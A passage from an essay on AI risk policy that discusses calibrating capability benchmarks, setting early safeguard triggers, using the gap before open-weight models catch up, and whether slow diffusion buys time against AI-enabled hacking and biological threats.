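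Between trials, companies would rely on cheap benchmarks already checked against trial results, which could reduce the detection delay to days. But one trial gives only one point of comparison between benchmark scores and uplift. Active Site's trial showed that a model can outscore most virologists without producing a detectable uplift, but it did not show what score would be enough to produce one. To estimate that score, researchers need at least one more trial, preferably one that detects an uplift.

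The relationship between benchmark scores and uplift can also change when people use models in a new way. A benchmark calibrated on RAND's chatbot trial would have predicted little uplift from Opus 4.6, because the trial did not include agents. Righetti also notes that models seem to beat most benchmarks within months, so researchers would have to keep replacing the tests and running more trials to calibrate the new ones. This would still be cheaper than running trials constantly.

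### Triggers and safeguards agreed in advance

Triggers agreed in advance would also shorten the response time. Tse and colleagues use "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early signs that a developer should strengthen its safeguards. They argue that developers should set the triggers lower for open-weight models, since developers can't add controls to these models after release.

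The growth formula gives a rough idea of how much lower the trigger should be. Suppose experts think models become dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, testers need two months to publish a result, and developers need four months to respond. Over those six months the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.17, so the trigger should be about 12.6 hours. If the horizons could be wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, a cautious trigger would be about 5.5 hours.

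Such caution causes false alarms. A trigger at 5.5 hours could require strict safeguards more than ten months before a model reached 40 hours, and meanwhile the filters might block ordinary biology students. Waiting until 40 hours avoids these problems but guarantees a late response if the trend continues.

This calculation relies on a forecast, and good forecasters can quickly lose confidence in theirs. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks. In November, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks,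 close to her original figure. Her first forecast may therefore have been better than she thought in March, though the old and new tasks aren't directly comparable.

Triggers should therefore depend on several kinds of evidence, and an outside body should help decide whether a model has reached them. Anthropic's central estimate was just below its threshold of two, so a small difference in the company's own assessment could have put it over.

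Righetti advises companies to build safeguards early. He separates the date when a company should start developing a safeguard from the date when it must work reliably. If filters take six months to build, a company that starts when the warning comes will need at least six months to respond, while one that has already tested them can switch them on almost at once. Using filters early also lets developers learn from customers' complaints and block fewer harmless questions.

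This is probably the best remedy for closed models, because it works even when the warning comes late or not at all, but it does little for open-weight models.

### Using the gap before open models catch up

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, assumes that dangerous capabilities will spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she calls the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and says governments and companies should use it to prepare. AISI similarly describes the open-weight gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

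Claude Mythos Preview provides a partial test. AISI reported on its hacking ability in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic gave selected defenders early access. An open-weight model that matched the later Mythos 5 arrived in November, so defenders had roughly seven months. The testers published early enough for that time to be useful, so measurement wasn't the main obstacle in this case.

It is less clear that defenders could do enough in seven months. Lambert's best guess is that patching the internet has sped up, and he takes reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system is working. But Axios reported in June that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Lee found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes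 into working attacks before users received the update.

Whether the buffer is long enough also depends on the danger. A well-run company can repair most of its software in a few months, but a country may need years to improve its defences against a pandemic. In biology, a buffer of three to seven months would therefore be far too short unless the work had begun long before the warning.

### Slow diffusion and the single attacker

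Skeptics can reply that this makes early detection less important than it seems, because the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend can be built without waiting for a warning. For example, good backups help protect a hospital against ransomware whether or not anyone has evaluated the attacker's model.

They also expect slow diffusion to provide time. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that people need time to change their habits even when a new product is free and available to everyone at once. They also describe a "capability-reliability gap", in which a system can do a task but not dependably enough for real use. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop partly because developers couldn't let them learn from crashes on public roads.

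This is a good answer for most of the economy, but one capable attacker, such as the hacktivist who targeted European political parties, can do harm without AI being widely adopted. Unreliability also doesn't protect people from hackers the way it protects them from unsafe cars. If an agent fails nine times out of ten and each attempt costs a few dollars, the attacker can keep trying. Unreliability offers more protection in biology, where a failed attempt uses up materials and time, and may injure the attacker or attract the police.

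Slow diffusion can even help the attacker, because defences have to spread too. To install one, a hospital may need a budget, a supplier and a weekend when it can switch off its systems. This is a strong reason to start deploying defences before any warning arrives.

Monitoring would still be useful to a hospital that has already started improving its security. If the hospital can afford only one improvement this year, evidence about which attacks AI has made easier would help it choose among better backups, better email filters and faster repairs, even if that evidence is six months old.
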